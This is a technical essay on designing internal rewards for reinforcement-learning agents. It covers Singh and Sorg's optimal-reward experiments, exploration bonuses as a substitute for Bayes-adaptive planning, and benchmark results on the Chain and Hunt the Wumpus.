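The bird's model causes this problem. Suppose that while wandering, the bird enters the dead end of the top corridor three times and finds nothing, then finds a worm there on its fourth visit and eats it. The model now has one success in four visits, so it predicts a one-in-four chance of a worm on each visit. The bird steps out and goes back in. It finds nothing, the estimate drops to one in five, and the bird tries again.

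The next worm is in one of the other corridors, and the top one stays empty until the bird eats elsewhere. The estimated chance of food in the top corridor keeps falling but never reaches zero, and the bird has never found food anywhere else, so the top corridor always looks like the best place to try. Singh and colleagues say that the model "hallucinates" food where the bird has found it before. A bird that moves at random ignores the model and eventually enters another corridor.

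The best weights the search found were 0.147 for having eaten and 0.989 for the inverse-recency bonus. With these weights, an action that the bird last took two steps ago in the same state earns a bonus of about 0.49, more than three times the reward for a worm, even though the designer places no value on novelty. According to Sorg, the bonus has to outweigh the model's false predictions of nearby food as well as encourage the bird to explore. The weight on eating still matters, because without it the bird would eat a worm only when eating happened to be the neglected action.

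A bonus that faded with experience would not be enough here, because the bird must search again after every meal for as long as it lives.

The belief-tracking agent shows how well the bird could do without seeing the worm. It learns a model that tracks which dead ends it has visited since it last ate, and it uses that model to plan. A bird that always checks the nearer unvisited dead end first needs 8⅔ steps per worm on average, or 0.1154 worms per step. The agent's measured score was 0.1153, which is practically optimal for a bird that can't see the worm. A bird that can see the worm gets 0.158, and no reward could make up the difference, because it comes from not seeing the worm.

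The bird with the best reward eats one worm every thirteen or fourteen steps, which is about 63 per cent of the way from the random agent's eating rate to the belief-tracking agent's. A bird that toured the three corridors in a fixed order, eating whatever it found, would do better, at about one worm every nine steps. The bonus probably wastes some of the bird's time, because it rewards every neglected action, including walking into walls and trying to eat where there is no worm.

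The comparison with the designer's reward overstates the bonus's benefit. Over 10,000 steps, the bird with the bonus eats more than 370 times as many worms as the bird without it, but the second bird acts at random only to break ties. A designer who saw it stuck in one corridor would probably have it take a random action on one step in ten, as Sorg did in Fish-or-Bait, and that might free it without changing its reward. Random action is a more demanding baseline, and the best reward still beats it by a factor of nearly seven over 10,000 steps and more than twelve over 200,000.

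Together, the two experiments show that short look-ahead is only one of the limitations a novelty bonus can make up for. Eight steps of look-ahead were enough to make the bonus worthless when the bird could see the worm, but when it couldn't, it gained the most from the bonus with unlimited look-ahead. An agent stops benefiting from a different reward only when no other limitation keeps it from the best possible behaviour, and planning further does not correct the mistakes in a false model.

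### A memory inside the reward

It is odd to describe this bird as forgetful, because calculating 1 − 1/c requires some part of it to record when it last took each action in each state. Only the reward function, not the planner, has access to the past.

A critic could therefore say that the experiment has little to do with goals, because the bird did better when the designer gave it a memory. She might have given the same record to the planner and left the reward alone. In the corridor world this would be easy, because the bird only needs to remember which dead ends it has checked since its last meal. Sorg's practical answer is that planning over everything an agent might believe generally involves many more states than planning over what it can observe, and so takes more computation. A bonus brings some information about the past into the agent's decisions without adding states to the plan.

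A later experiment in Sorg's thesis supports the view that much of the benefit comes from the record of the past. He used a slightly different corridor world, in which one move in ten goes in a random direction and the bird gets its point when it eats, so a look-ahead of seven is enough. He hid the worm again and also limited the bird's look-ahead this time. An algorithm adjusted the reward during the bird's life.

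Sorg compared two sets of rewards. Rewards in the first set could assign a separate value to every pair of observation and action, but did not depend on earlier events. Birds with these rewards did poorly. The second set included an inverse-recency bonus for places, which grows with the time since the bird last visited a square. He preferred this to the original bonus because it directs the bird more directly towards corridors it has not checked. With this set, adjusting the reward helped at every look-ahead he reported. The gain was small for a bird that looked one step ahead and much larger for birds that looked further.

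In contrast, birds that kept the designer's reward did worse if they planned more than one step ahead. A bird that looks one step ahead eats any worm it is standing on and otherwise wanders, which at least takes it to other corridors. A bird that looks further ahead can plan its way back to where it last found food.

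## Rewards for play and penalties for what the agent cannot predict

In both corridor experiments, the best reward sent the bird towards places and actions it had neglected, which suits a bird that can't work out where to go next. For an agent with too little time to learn, the best added reward is for something quite familiar, and for an agent whose model is wrong about one particular place, it is for keeping away from what the agent can't predict.

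### Two boxes and a short life

In 2009, Singh and colleagues tested a slow-learning agent with a short lifetime in a six-by-six grid. Barriers with gaps divide the grid into four rooms, and two of the four corners hold a box. The agent can move in four directions, open a box, or eat. After the agent opens a box, it is half-open for one time step and then fully open. A closed box contains food, which escapes once the box is fully open, so the agent must open the box and eat on the next step. At each step, an open box closes with probability 0.1, and then it contains food again.

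The designer wants the agent to eat as often as possible. The agent is a Q-learner, as in Fish-or-Bait, but here the boxes' corners vary from life to life, so an agent that used another agent's value estimates would often walk to the wrong corners.

The search covered rewards that depend on whether the agent is hungry and whether each box is closed, half-open or open. They can't depend on where the agent is, so it must learn the way to the boxes. Singh and colleagues tried 54,000 of these rewards and averaged the results over 200 sampled worlds. For each reward, they tried several learning rates and several settings for how often the agent acted at random, and kept the best combination, so the designer's reward benefited from tuning about as much as the others did.

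They ran the experiment in two versions. In the first, there is food throughout a life of 10,000 steps. In the second, the "step" condition, a life lasts 20,000 steps and the boxes stay empty for the first 10,000. This is meant as an extreme case of a childhood in which an animal can play but can't yet do anything that counts towards its fitness. The 2010 article by Singh and colleagues gives the best rewards for both:

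| Situation | Best reward with food throughout | Best reward with food in the second half only |
|---|---|---|
| Has just eaten, both boxes open | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Has just eaten, one box open | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Hungry, one box half-open | 0.1 or 0.2 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, neither box half-open | −0.01 to −0.05 | −0.05 |

In the step condition, a hungry agent gets a reward of −0.01 for opening a box and −0.05 otherwise, so opening a box is better by 0.04 even though its reward is negative. With γ at 0.99, an agent that is always hungry has a discounted return of −5 if it never opens a box and about −4.6 if it opens one every ten steps. The difference is small, but opening boxes is the only way the agent can increase its reward during the first 10,000 steps.

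It therefore spends the first half of its life learning the way to the boxes and opening them repeatedly. When the food arrives, the agent still has to learn to eat, but it already knows how to get to the boxes. From then on, it eats at an almost constant rate.

An agent given the designer's reward receives one value when it has just eaten and another at all other times. In the first half of the step condition it cannot eat, so its reward is the same whatever it does, and it has no reason to prefer a route that leads to a box. It can begin to learn that opening boxes leads to food only after step 10,000, and its rate of eating then climbs gradually.

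The first agent's behavior is only loosely "play", because opening a box is a necessary step towards a meal. The researchers had included the state of the boxes in the search set so that a reward could encourage opening them, and the search determined only how large that reward should be. It is not a novelty reward, because the thousandth opening earns as much as the first. An exploration bonus would also have sent the agent to the two corners without a box.

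Singh and colleagues expected the reward for play to be more striking in the step condition. Its effect on the agent's behaviour is more striking there, but the reward listed in the table is smaller. In the step condition, opening a box earns the agent 0.04 more than leaving things as they are, compared with 0.12 to 0.25 more when food is available throughout. Perhaps a small incentive is enough when there are no meals to compete with it. The search was also coarse, so the exact values deserve little weight.

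### When play costs food

The best reward also leads the agent to run back and forth between the boxes. An open box takes ten steps on average to close, and the walk to the other box usually takes fewer, so the agent eats more often if it alternates. The researchers chose the closing probability to produce this effect. With the designer's reward, the agent mostly waits beside one box for it to close. One reason for the difference, shown in the table, is that a meal earns more when both boxes are open than when only one is.

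Agents with some of the other rewards kept both boxes open even more of the time but ate less. Eating takes a step that the agent could instead use to set off for the other box, so if open boxes earn too much reward compared with meals, it doesn't stop to eat.

The same balance appears in a companion experiment from 2009, in which one corner of the grid has food and another has water. Fitness depends only on food, but the agent can't eat while it is thirsty. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 rewards. Every reward that beat the best version of the designer's reward gave a hungry agent less when it was thirsty than when it wasn't. The agent did best when this difference was 0.04, and its performance fell quickly when the difference was larger or smaller. Some rewards kept the agent's thirst down far better than the best one did, but the agent then spent so much time drinking that it ate too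 little.

A penalty for thirst is useful in this world for a reason unrelated to curiosity. Thirst prevents eating no matter where the food and water are, and a short-lived agent does better if it doesn't have to discover that for itself.

### How a penalty can make an agent explore

The best versions of the designer's reward in Boxes give a hungry agent −0.005 when food is available throughout and −0.01 in the step condition, although the designer doesn't care about hunger itself. An agent that got 0 for hunger did much worse. Singh and colleagues attribute this to *optimistic starting values*, the same effect that the constant c had in Fish-or-Bait.

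For Q-learning with a table of estimates, a little algebra shows that the effect is exact. Add a constant c to every reward:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + c + γ max Q(s′, b)]

Now define P(s, a) as Q(s, a) − c/(1 − γ). Substituting this into the update makes the terms in c cancel, which leaves

P(s, a) ← (1 − α) P(s, a) + α [r + γ max P(s′, b)].

Suppose a constant c is added to every reward in a task that never ends. Let Q be the agent's value estimates, and let P = Q − c/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. P then follows the ordinary Q-learning update for the original reward. Because P and Q rank the actions in the same order, the agent behaves like an ordinary Q-learner with different starting estimates. If Q starts at 0, P starts at −c/(1 − γ). With γ at 0.99, a penalty of 0.01 per step (c = −0.01) is therefore equivalent to starting every estimate at 1.

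In *Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping*, Sun, Han and colleagues (2022) extended this equivalence to agents that use neural networks instead of tables. In a simple maze with a reward only at the goal, their agent learned faster with a constant penalty than with an exploration bonus based on visit counts. They point out that a learner gets a bonus for a new action only after trying it, whereas an optimistic starting value makes the action attractive beforehand. A bird that plans with the inverse-recency bonus doesn't have this problem, because it can calculate the bonus in advance. In *The Effect of Representation and Knowledge on Goal-Directed Exploration with Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms*, Koenig and Simmons proved that either a penalty for every action or different starting values is enough to make the search for a goal tractable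 for Q-learning.

So an agent can look curious even when its reward doesn't depend on novelty. The effect is temporary, because a constant penalty no longer affects which action looks best once the estimates approach their true values, but the extra reward for opening a box continues throughout the agent's life.

This also helps separate the two effects in Boxes. The best version of the designer's reward already has a penalty tuned to encourage exploration, so the best reward overall can beat it only by assigning different values to different box states.

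### A room that the model gets wrong

In the Dark Room world of Sorg and colleagues, the next bird has unlimited look-ahead, can always see the worm and lives for 200,000 steps. Worms appear alternately in the top right and bottom right corners. The bird's difficulty is a dark room in the centre, where it can't sense which of two squares it is in. One move in ten goes in a random direction.

The bird's model treats the dark room as a single place. When the bird moves from the room's upper square to its lower one, it observes no change, so the model records that the move did nothing. The model also records that leaving the room leads sometimes to the top and sometimes to the bottom, as if by chance. A bird that wants to reach the bottom therefore walks in from the top and walks out again, expecting that it may come out at the bottom. It comes out at the top and tries again, and with the designer's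 reward it never learns to cross the room.

Sorg and colleagues added two terms to the reward. The first depends on how wrong the model has recently been. Whenever the bird takes an action, the error for each possible outcome is 1 − p if that outcome occurs and −p if it doesn't, where p is the probability that the model gave it. The bird keeps a running average, μ, of these errors:

μ ← μ + 0.1 (error − μ)

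The reward term is the square of μ, averaged over the three things the model predicts separately: the bird's location, the worm's location and whether the bird is hungry.

Chance alone produces little error of this kind. If a move succeeds nine times in ten and the model gives success a probability of 0.9, the error for success is 0.1 nine times and −0.9 once, which averages zero. In the dark room, the errors tend to have the same sign for as long as the bird keeps entering on the same side. Suppose the model gives even odds of coming out at the bottom, and the bird comes out at the top five times in a row. If the odds stayed the same, μ would reach about −0.2. An average over the bird's whole life would miss most of this error, because the model's probabilities are also lifetime averages.

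The second term is a bonus for actions the bird has rarely tried, roughly 1/(n + 1) after n attempts. Without it, a penalty for prediction errors could keep the bird from learning anything, because a new model is wrong almost everywhere. The bonus shrinks permanently as the bird gains experience. The penalty starts at zero, grows where predictions fail and lasts only where they keep failing.

The best weights were 0.267 for eating, −0.963 for model error and 0.047 for rarely tried actions. The penalty for model error is small despite its large weight, because squaring and averaging shrink the error term. In the example of five failures, the penalty is about 0.013, or a twentieth of the reward for a meal. That was still enough to make the bird take the longer route around the dark room.

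With the designer's reward, the bird ate 0.0138 worms per step, or one every 72 steps. With the best reward, it ate 0.0895 per step, or one every 11 steps. A bird that avoids the room can eat at most 0.0903 per step. Sorg notes that an agent that tracked which dark square it was in would probably walk straight through and do better, but he didn't build one.

He compares the penalty for model error to anxiety. The penalty is nearly the opposite of the playroom agent's reward for surprises, which led to learning because that agent's model improved with practice. The bird's model of the dark room doesn't improve however often the bird visits, because the model can't represent which half of the room the bird is in.

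A model-error term can therefore be useful with either sign. Bratman and colleagues included one in their later experiments and let a search choose its weight. A positive weight encourages an agent to practise what its model hasn't yet learned, and a negative one encourages it to avoid dark rooms. The better sign depends on whether more experience would correct the error.

### The same reward in a different world

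Weights as precise as −0.963 might work only on the map where the search found them. To test this, Sorg and colleagues put the same bird in a second world, Windy, with a fan in the bottom middle square. The fan always blows away from the worm, and on that square 95 per cent of the bird's moves fail and the wind pushes it back. In the bird's model, its next location doesn't depend on where the worm is, so the model can't represent a wind that changes direction with the worm. With the designer's reward, the bird tries to force its way past the fan when it would be quicker to go round.

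They searched for the best reward in Windy, then tried each world's best reward in the other. They also tried a third reward, made by rounding the weights. These are the results in worms per step:

| Reward | Weights for eating, model error and rarely tried actions | Dark Room | Windy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designer's | 1, 0, 0 | 0.0138 | 0.0335 |
| Best found in Dark Room | 0.267, −0.963, 0.047 | 0.0895 | 0.0782 |
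| Best found in Windy | 0.219, −0.975, 0.048 | 0.0896 | 0.0806 |
| Rounded | 0.25, −1, 0.05 | 0.0896 | 0.0801 |
| Best possible while avoiding the trap | – | 0.0903 | 0.0826 |

In both worlds, the rounded reward recovers at least about 95 per cent of the gap between the designer's reward and the best detour. In Dark Room, it does very slightly better than the best reward the search found there, which is possible because the search was approximate.

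The transfer works because the added terms depend on the bird's own experience rather than on particular squares. But the two worlds are also very alike, each with one trap that the model can't represent and a longer, safe route around it. If the only way to the worms led through the dark room, the same penalty might leave the bird with less food. Sorg and colleagues call the result "small and preliminary", which seems right.

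### Height as a reward for a swinging arm

Their last experiment uses Acrobot, a standard test problem. An arm with two links hangs from a fixed joint, and the agent can apply torque only at the joint between the links. The agent has to swing the tip to one link's length above the fixed joint. The designer counts the time steps the agent needs to do this 50 times, so her reward is −1 per step.

The arm's state consists of two angles and two speeds, all of which vary continuously. A table can't have a row for every possible value, so the agent divides each range into k bins and makes a Q-learning estimate from overlapping groups of cells. With a small k, it generalises quickly but confuses states that call for different actions. Increasing k lets it make finer distinctions, but it then learns about fewer states from each experience. No value of k is obviously best, and Q-learning is probably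 not the best possible learning rule either.

Sorg and colleagues searched over rewards that combine a constant with the height of the tip, h, which runs from −1 when the arm hangs straight down to 1 when it points straight up. The goal is at 0.5. At every resolution, the best reward they found was close to

−0.1 + h.

This beat the designer's reward at every resolution except the lowest, k = 2, where the agent's estimates were too crude for the height to help. For many values of k, changing the reward helped more than improving the resolution.

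The designer's reward is the same per step for a swing that almost reaches the line as for hanging still. Rewarding height lets the agent detect that it is getting closer. Some of the gain must therefore come from the designer's knowledge of the task, which she could have used in other ways, such as setting better starting values.

The reward is also a poor description of what she wants. It is positive whenever h is above 0.1, so although it suits a less skilled learner, an agent that could hold the tip between 0.1 and 0.5 could keep collecting reward without ever finishing.

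The following table includes the earlier experiments with Fish-or-Bait and the corridors.

| What limits the agent | World | Added reward that compensates | What the agent then does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short life, slow learning | Fish-or-Bait | A penalty for fish in medium-length lives and for worms in long ones | Concentrates on the food that is worth its time |
| Short life, slow learning | Boxes | A little more for opening a box than for doing nothing | Learns the way to the boxes before there is food in them |
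| Short life, slow learning | Food and water | A small penalty for thirst | Drinks often enough to be able to eat |
| Look-ahead of less than eight steps | Corridors, worm visible | An inverse-recency bonus | Searches methodically until the worm is within its look-ahead |
| No memory of where it has searched | Corridors, worm hidden | A large inverse-recency bonus | Leaves the place where it last found food |
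| A model that confuses two squares | Dark Room | A penalty for persistent model error and a small bonus for rarely tried actions | Goes round the dark room |
| A model that ignores how the wind depends on the worm | Windy | Almost the same penalty and bonus | Goes round the fan |
| Coarse value estimates and an imperfect learning rule | Acrobot | A reward for height | Learns from swings that fall short |

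## Exploration bonuses as a substitute for planning over beliefs

In most of the experiments so far, the designer guessed from her agent's limitations what kind of extra reward might help, then used a search to find its size. Theory can supply the bonus itself for one common limitation, which is planning as if there were nothing more to learn. An agent that plans this way places no value on learning, and a reward for actions it is uncertain about can substitute for that missing value.

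### Planning over states and beliefs

An agent that doesn't know which world it is in can hold a *belief*, b, which assigns a probability to each possible world. After every step it updates b by Bayes' rule, which raises the probability of worlds that made the latest observation likely and lowers that of the others. The Bayes-optimal agent treats the pair of state and belief as its situation, and plans over such pairs:

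Q(s, b, a) = R_b(s, a) + γ Σ P_b(s′ | s, a) V(s′, b′)

R_b and P_b are the rewards and transition probabilities averaged over the worlds in b, and V is the value of the best action in the next situation. The formula differs from ordinary planning mainly in the term b′, the belief the agent will hold after it sees what happens. Including b′ lets the plan account for the better choices the agent will make once it knows more.

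The smallest useful example is a *bandit*, a choice among slot machines called arms. One arm is known to give a reward of 0.55 on every pull. The other gives either 1 every time or 0 every time, with equal probability, and the agent has two pulls left.

If it tries the unknown arm first, it expects 0.5 from that pull and then knows which kind of arm it has. Half the time it pulls the same arm again for 1, and half the time it goes back to the known arm for 0.55. The total is

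0.5 + (0.5 × 1) + (0.5 × 0.55) = 1.275.

Two pulls of the known arm bring only 1.10, so the Bayes-optimal agent tries the unknown one. It gives up 0.05 on the first pull and expects to gain 0.225 on the second. In *BAMDP Shaping*, Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024) call this gain the value of information, meaning the increase in an optimal agent's expected return that comes from what it has learned. By this measure, even new facts have no value if they can't improve a later choice.

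Lidayan and colleagues also describe a caterpillar that hatches on a weed, where eating reliably gives it a reward of 21. Crawling to a neighbouring bush gives a reward of −5, and one time in ten the bush has better food. If the caterpillar gives enough weight to later meals, it should make the trip. If it discounts them heavily, the trip would on average lose more discounted reward than it gained, so the Bayes-optimal choice is to stay on the weed, even though the caterpillar may then never find out that the bush was better.

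Since this agent already explores as much as its goal warrants, terminal curiosity can't help it and may hurt it. With one pull left, for instance, a bonus of 0.1 for pulling an uncertain arm would make the agent choose that arm, whose average reward is 0.5, over a certain reward of 0.55.

### Too many beliefs to plan over

The formula is difficult to use because it has to cover so many situations. Suppose each arm gives a reward of 1 with some unknown probability and 0 otherwise, so the agent's belief depends on how often each arm has won and lost. After 100 pulls in total, there are 176,851 possible win-loss records with two arms and about 5 × 10²¹ with ten.

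Bandit problems have a way around this. In the 1970s John Gittins showed that, with discounted rewards and independent arms, the agent can calculate an index for each arm from that arm's record and pull the arm with the highest index. But as Kolter and Ng (2009) note in *Near-Bayesian Exploration in Polynomial Time*, the method doesn't extend to problems with many states. In those problems, an action also moves the agent, which changes what it can learn next.

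*Learning is planning* (2012) describes how even a very small world produces a belief problem that quickly becomes unmanageable. Even keeping every choice close to Bayes-optimal is intractable. In many cases, an agent can feasibly stay close to Bayes-optimal on all but a *polynomial* number of steps, meaning a number that grows no faster than some fixed power of quantities such as the number of states. Arumugam and Singh (2022), in *Planning to the Information Horizon of BAMDPs via Epistemic State Abstraction*, propose measuring a problem's difficulty by how hard it is, in the worst case, to gather the information that would remove the agent's uncertainty.

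Simulation can approximate the full calculation. The algorithm in *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search* (2012) repeatedly draws a possible world from the agent's current belief and simulates a future in it. Averaging over these futures estimates the value of each sequence of actions, including the value of what the agent would learn along the way. The method worked in a world with infinitely many states, but it needs many simulations for each decision. An exploration bonus takes much less computation because the agent can keep using an ordinary planner with a different reward.

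### Freezing the belief

The planner that the bonus has to repair uses the formula

Q_b(s, a) = R_b(s, a) + γ Σ P_b(s′ | s, a) V_b(s′).

Here b replaces the b′ of the Bayes-optimal version. The agent plans in a single average world (the *mean MDP*, in the literature) as if its belief will stay fixed, although it updates the belief after each real step.

In the example, this planner values the unknown arm at 0.5 a pull and the known arm at 0.55, so it pulls the known arm twice and gets 1.10. With a thousand pulls left, it would still choose the known arm every time and get 550, while a Bayes-optimal agent could expect about 775.

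Any bonus above 0.05 for the unknown arm corrects the first choice. The standard deviation of the agent's belief about that arm (the payoff's typical distance from its average of 0.5) is 0.5, so a bonus of more than 0.1 times the standard deviation is enough. After one pull the agent knows what the arm pays, so the standard deviation and the bonus drop to zero, and the agent makes the right second choice as well. It earns the designer 1.275 on average, as much as the Bayes-optimal agent, so the bonus fully mitigates the 0.175 loss caused by the bound.

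The bonus is an imperfect repair because it ignores how many pulls are left. With one pull remaining, the same bonus makes the agent choose the unknown arm and lose 0.05, since the agent cannot use what it learns on a later pull.

If the known arm's payoff is raised to 0.9, trying the unknown arm lowers the agent's expected payoff on that pull by 0.4. What it learns raises its expected payoff by 0.05 on each later pull, so exploring is worthwhile only with at least ten pulls left. A fixed bonus below 0.4 never gets the agent to explore, even with a thousand pulls left, while one above 0.4 gets it to explore even on its last pull. The designer could vary the bonus with the number of pulls left, but to set it correctly she would have to calculate the value of information herself, which the bonus was meant to avoid.

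### A bonus from the spread of the belief

Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2012), in *Variance-Based Rewards for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, turned the standard deviation into a general bonus for planners with frozen beliefs:

bonus(s, a) = β_R σ_R(s, a) + β_P √( Σ σ²_P(s′ | s, a) )

Here σ_R is the standard deviation of the agent's belief about the reward for taking action a in state s. Each σ_P is the standard deviation of its belief about the probability of landing in a particular next state s′, and the sum runs over the possible next states. The designer chooses the weights β_R and β_P.

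These quantities measure what the agent doesn't know and exclude randomness in the world. Suppose the agent knows that an arm gives a reward of 1 or 0 with equal probability. The reward varies as much as it can for an arm with those two outcomes, but the agent gets no bonus for pulling it because it already knows the odds.

Why should a multiple of the standard deviation be the right size? The proof starts from Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for a random quantity X of any shape with mean μ and standard deviation σ:

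Pr( |X − μ| ≥ η ) ≤ σ² / η²

Setting η to σ/√ρ makes the right-hand side equal to ρ. If ρ is 0.01, the true reward lies within ten standard deviations of the agent's estimate with at least 99 per cent probability, so an agent that adds ten standard deviations to its estimate will very probably overestimate the reward. The same reasoning applies to the transition probabilities, but their bonus has an extra factor of γS/(1 − γ), where S is the number of states. The extra factor is needed because an error about where an action leads can affect all later rewards.

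With bonuses this large, the agent's planned values are very probably at least as high as the true values everywhere. The rest of the proof follows from this property, called *optimism*. The agent carries out the plan with the highest planned value. If that plan uses only familiar actions, the agent's estimates are accurate and the bonuses are small, so the plan earns about its planned value, which is at least as high as the true value of the best possible plan. If the plan includes unfamiliar actions, the agent may do badly, but it learns something about them. Because the number of unfamiliar actions is limited, so is the number of times the agent can do badly.

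The theorem makes this precise. Let C(s, a) be the number of times the agent must take action a in state s before the bonus for it becomes small. Then, with probability at least 1 − 4δ, the agent follows a policy within 4ε of the best available from its current state, on all but a number of steps proportional (ignoring logarithms) to

Σ C(s, a) / ( ε (1 − γ)² ).

C depends on the *prior*, the belief the agent starts with. If the agent knows that each action always has the same effect, trying each one once is enough.

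### What the guarantee leaves out

The theorem doesn't limit when the bad steps occur, and it evaluates each policy from the agent's current state. Strehl and Littman (2008), whose earlier work has a guarantee of the same form, explain the consequence in *An analysis of model-based Interval Estimation for Markov Decision Processes*. An agent's first action might permanently send it into either a rich region or a poor one. If it lands in the poor one, it can satisfy the guarantee by doing as well there as any agent could. An agent that walks into a pit also satisfies the guarantee from then on, because all policies are equally good there.

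The theorem also doesn't show that the agent comes close to Bayes-optimal behaviour. It compares the agent with the best policy in the true world. Finding that policy may take a lot of exploration, and we've seen that a Bayes-optimal caterpillar can reasonably decline to look for it. The theorem assumes that the true world is drawn at random from the prior, and that experience with one action never increases the number of tries another action needs. The proof covers a version of the agent that replans only when it has tried some action often enough, whereas the agent in the experiments replans at every step.

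The weights that the proof requires are also very large. For a world with five states, two actions and rewards no greater than 1, with γ at 0.99 and δ at 0.05, the formula gives a β_P of about 31,000. If an action has two possible outcomes, with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, the agent would have to try it some 300 million times before its bonus fell below 1. The theorem is therefore better evidence for the form of the bonus than for its size. In the experiments, the weights came from a search rather than the formula, and each search is a small optimal reward problem.

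### Counting tries

Two simpler bonuses depend only on n, the number of times the agent has taken a given action in a given state. Strehl and Littman used β/√n. Kolter and Ng used β/(n + 1), where n also includes any imaginary tries from the prior.

| Tries, n | 1/√n | 1/(n + 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.09 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |

The formulas measure different things. The likely error in an average of n observations shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so β/√n reflects how wrong the agent's estimate may still be. Kolter and Ng derived theirs from how much one more observation could change the agent's beliefs. They proved that it shifts the predicted probabilities by at most 2/(n + 1) in total. After 100 tries, one more will hardly move the estimate, even though it may still be noticeably off.

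The error matters when the goal is to find the best policy in the true world, but a Bayes-optimal agent considers only changes in its beliefs that could increase its reward in the time it has. Kolter and Ng therefore compared their agent with the Bayes-optimal one. With β set to 2H², where H is the number of steps the agent plans ahead, their agent comes within ε of Bayes-optimal value on all but about SAH⁶/ε² steps, again ignoring logarithms (A is the number of actions). This bound is smaller than comparable bounds for finding the best policy, as one would expect, since matching the Bayes-optimal agent is easier.

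The drawback is that the agent may settle permanently on the wrong action. Kolter and Ng proved this for any bonus that shrinks faster than 1/√n, using another pair of arms. One gives a reward of 1 three-quarters of the time and 0 otherwise, and the other always gives slightly less than 0.75. A run of bad luck can pull the agent's estimate for the first arm below the second arm's reward by more than the bonus makes up. The agent then switches to the second arm, where it has nothing to learn, and never goes back. For some gap between the two arms, the chance of this is more than 15 per cent. The loss on each pull is small, though, and Kolter and Ng point out that Bayes-optimal behaviour has the same property, which may not be a flaw.

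When the prior treats every action in every state as a separate unknown, the variance-based bonus for transitions is at most β_P/√(n + 1), so Sorg and colleagues in effect derived Strehl and Littman's bonus in a different way. Strehl and Littman had derived it earlier from confidence intervals, without an ideal Bayesian planner in mind, but one can also interpret it as compensation for planning with a frozen belief.

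### The Chain

The Chain is a standard test with five states in a row. One action moves the agent forward one state and earns nothing until the last state. There, the agent stays put and earns 1 each time it takes that action. The other action sends the agent back to the start and earns an immediate reward of 0.2. One time in five, the agent slips and gets the result of the action it didn't choose. The best policy is to always choose the forward action, but an agent that has tried only the first few states may well prefer the 0.2.

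Sorg and colleagues gave every agent the same prior and the same correct updating, so that the agents differed only in how they planned. Two of the rivals used no bonus. BEETLE plans over beliefs directly, after compressing them. BOSS draws several worlds from its belief and plans as if it could choose, in each state, which of those worlds it was in. These are the total rewards over 1,000 steps, averaged over 500 runs:

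| Agent | Knows all but one shared slip rate | Knows all but one slip rate per action | Treats every action in every state as unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEETLE | 3,650 | 3,648 | 1,754 |
| BOSS | 3,657 | 3,651 | 3,003 |
| Frozen belief, no bonus | 3,642 | 3,257 | 3,078 |
| Frozen belief, β/(n + 1) | 3,645 | 3,642 | 3,430 |
| Frozen belief, β/√n | 3,645 | 3,642 | 3,462 |
| Frozen belief, variance-based bonus | 3,645 | 3,637 | 3,465 |

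An agent that knew the world from the start would expect 3,677 in reward. When all states share one slip rate, even the planner without a bonus comes close, because it learns about every state from each step it takes, without having to seek out information.

In the last column, where the agent has to find everything out, all three bonuses help. The variance-based bonus recovers about 65 per cent of what the planner without a bonus loses. With standard errors between 20 and 50, the differences among the bonuses are too small to matter. BEETLE comes nearest to doing the calculation properly but does worst by far in this column, so a crude version of the right plan can be worse than a simple plan with a suitable bonus. These comparisons need some caution because the researchers tuned the size of each bonus separately for each column and took BEETLE's scores from published results.

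Kolter and Ng ran their own test on the Chain, planning six steps ahead. Their theorem required a β of 72, but 2.5 worked best for both count bonuses, β/(n + 1) and β/√n. At that value, β/(n + 1) did better. They warned that such a tiny world is not a rigorous test.

### Hunting the wumpus

In Hunt the Wumpus, adapted from an old computer game, exploring is dangerous and the agent can't learn from a fatal mistake. The agent starts in the corner of a four-by-four cave. One square holds a beast called the wumpus, and every other square has a pit with probability 0.2. Entering the wumpus's square or a pit ends the episode. The agent detects a stench next to the wumpus and a breeze next to a pit, but can't tell which direction they come from. It has one arrow. The designer's reward is 1 for killing the wumpus, 0 for missing or dying, and -0.01 for every other step. The cave is different in every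 episode, so the agent starts each one knowing only the odds of each layout.

Suppose the agent has visited the corner square and the two squares next to it, and felt a breeze in both of those. Three unvisited squares border the explored ones. The one diagonal from the corner touches both breezy squares. By Bayes' rule, the chance of a pit is 0.86 there and 0.31 in each of the other two.

The standard deviation of the agent's belief about a pit is 0.35 for the diagonal square and 0.46 for the others, which are safer. The variance-based bonus therefore favours the safer squares, as does the goal of staying alive. Their standard deviation was 0.40 before the agent felt any breeze. It rose without the agent visiting them because the agent became less certain whether they contained pits. A count bonus doesn't depend on these beliefs, so it is the same for stepping into either kind of square and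 for turning on the spot in a way the agent hasn't tried.

Sorg and colleagues ran 500 episodes for each agent:

| Agent | Best weight found | Designer's reward per episode |
|---|---|---|
| Variance-based bonus | 0.24 | 0.508 |
| β/(n + 1) | 0.012 | 0.293 |
| β/√n | 0.012 | 0.291 |
| Frozen belief, no bonus | – | 0.266 |
| BOSS | – | 0.183 |

BOSS turns and shoots at the start because it plans as if it could choose its world, and it chooses one where the wumpus is straight ahead. The planner without a bonus walks in a straight line until it feels a breeze, then usually shoots towards the largest unexplored area. It places no value on looking further before it shoots, because it plans as if it would learn nothing by looking.

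The weights found by the search make the count bonuses barely larger than the cost of a step, and agents with these bonuses behave much like the agent with no bonus. An agent with a large β/√n bonus does far worse and spends most of its time on safe, uninformative actions such as turning in circles. The agent with the variance-based bonus does well over a wide range of weights.

Sorg and colleagues had no Bayes-optimal agent to compare these scores with, so it isn't clear how much of the possible gain the bonus captures. It doesn't capture all of it, because the agent sometimes keeps locating pits after it has worked out where the wumpus is. It does this because the bonus still rewards it for finding out. This is the same mistake as trying the unknown arm on the last pull, but here it may also kill the agent.

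Ma and Lee (2025) object in *EUBRL* to adding a bonus at all. When the agent knows little, its estimate of the ordinary reward is unreliable too, and adding a bonus to a bad estimate leaves the error in place to spread through the plan. They blend the two instead:

reward = (1 − u) × estimated reward + u × uncertainty

where u runs from 0, when the agent is certain, to 1, when it is as uncertain as it can be. Applied to the unknown arm before the first pull, the formula ignores the estimate of 0.5 altogether and rewards the agent purely for its uncertainty.

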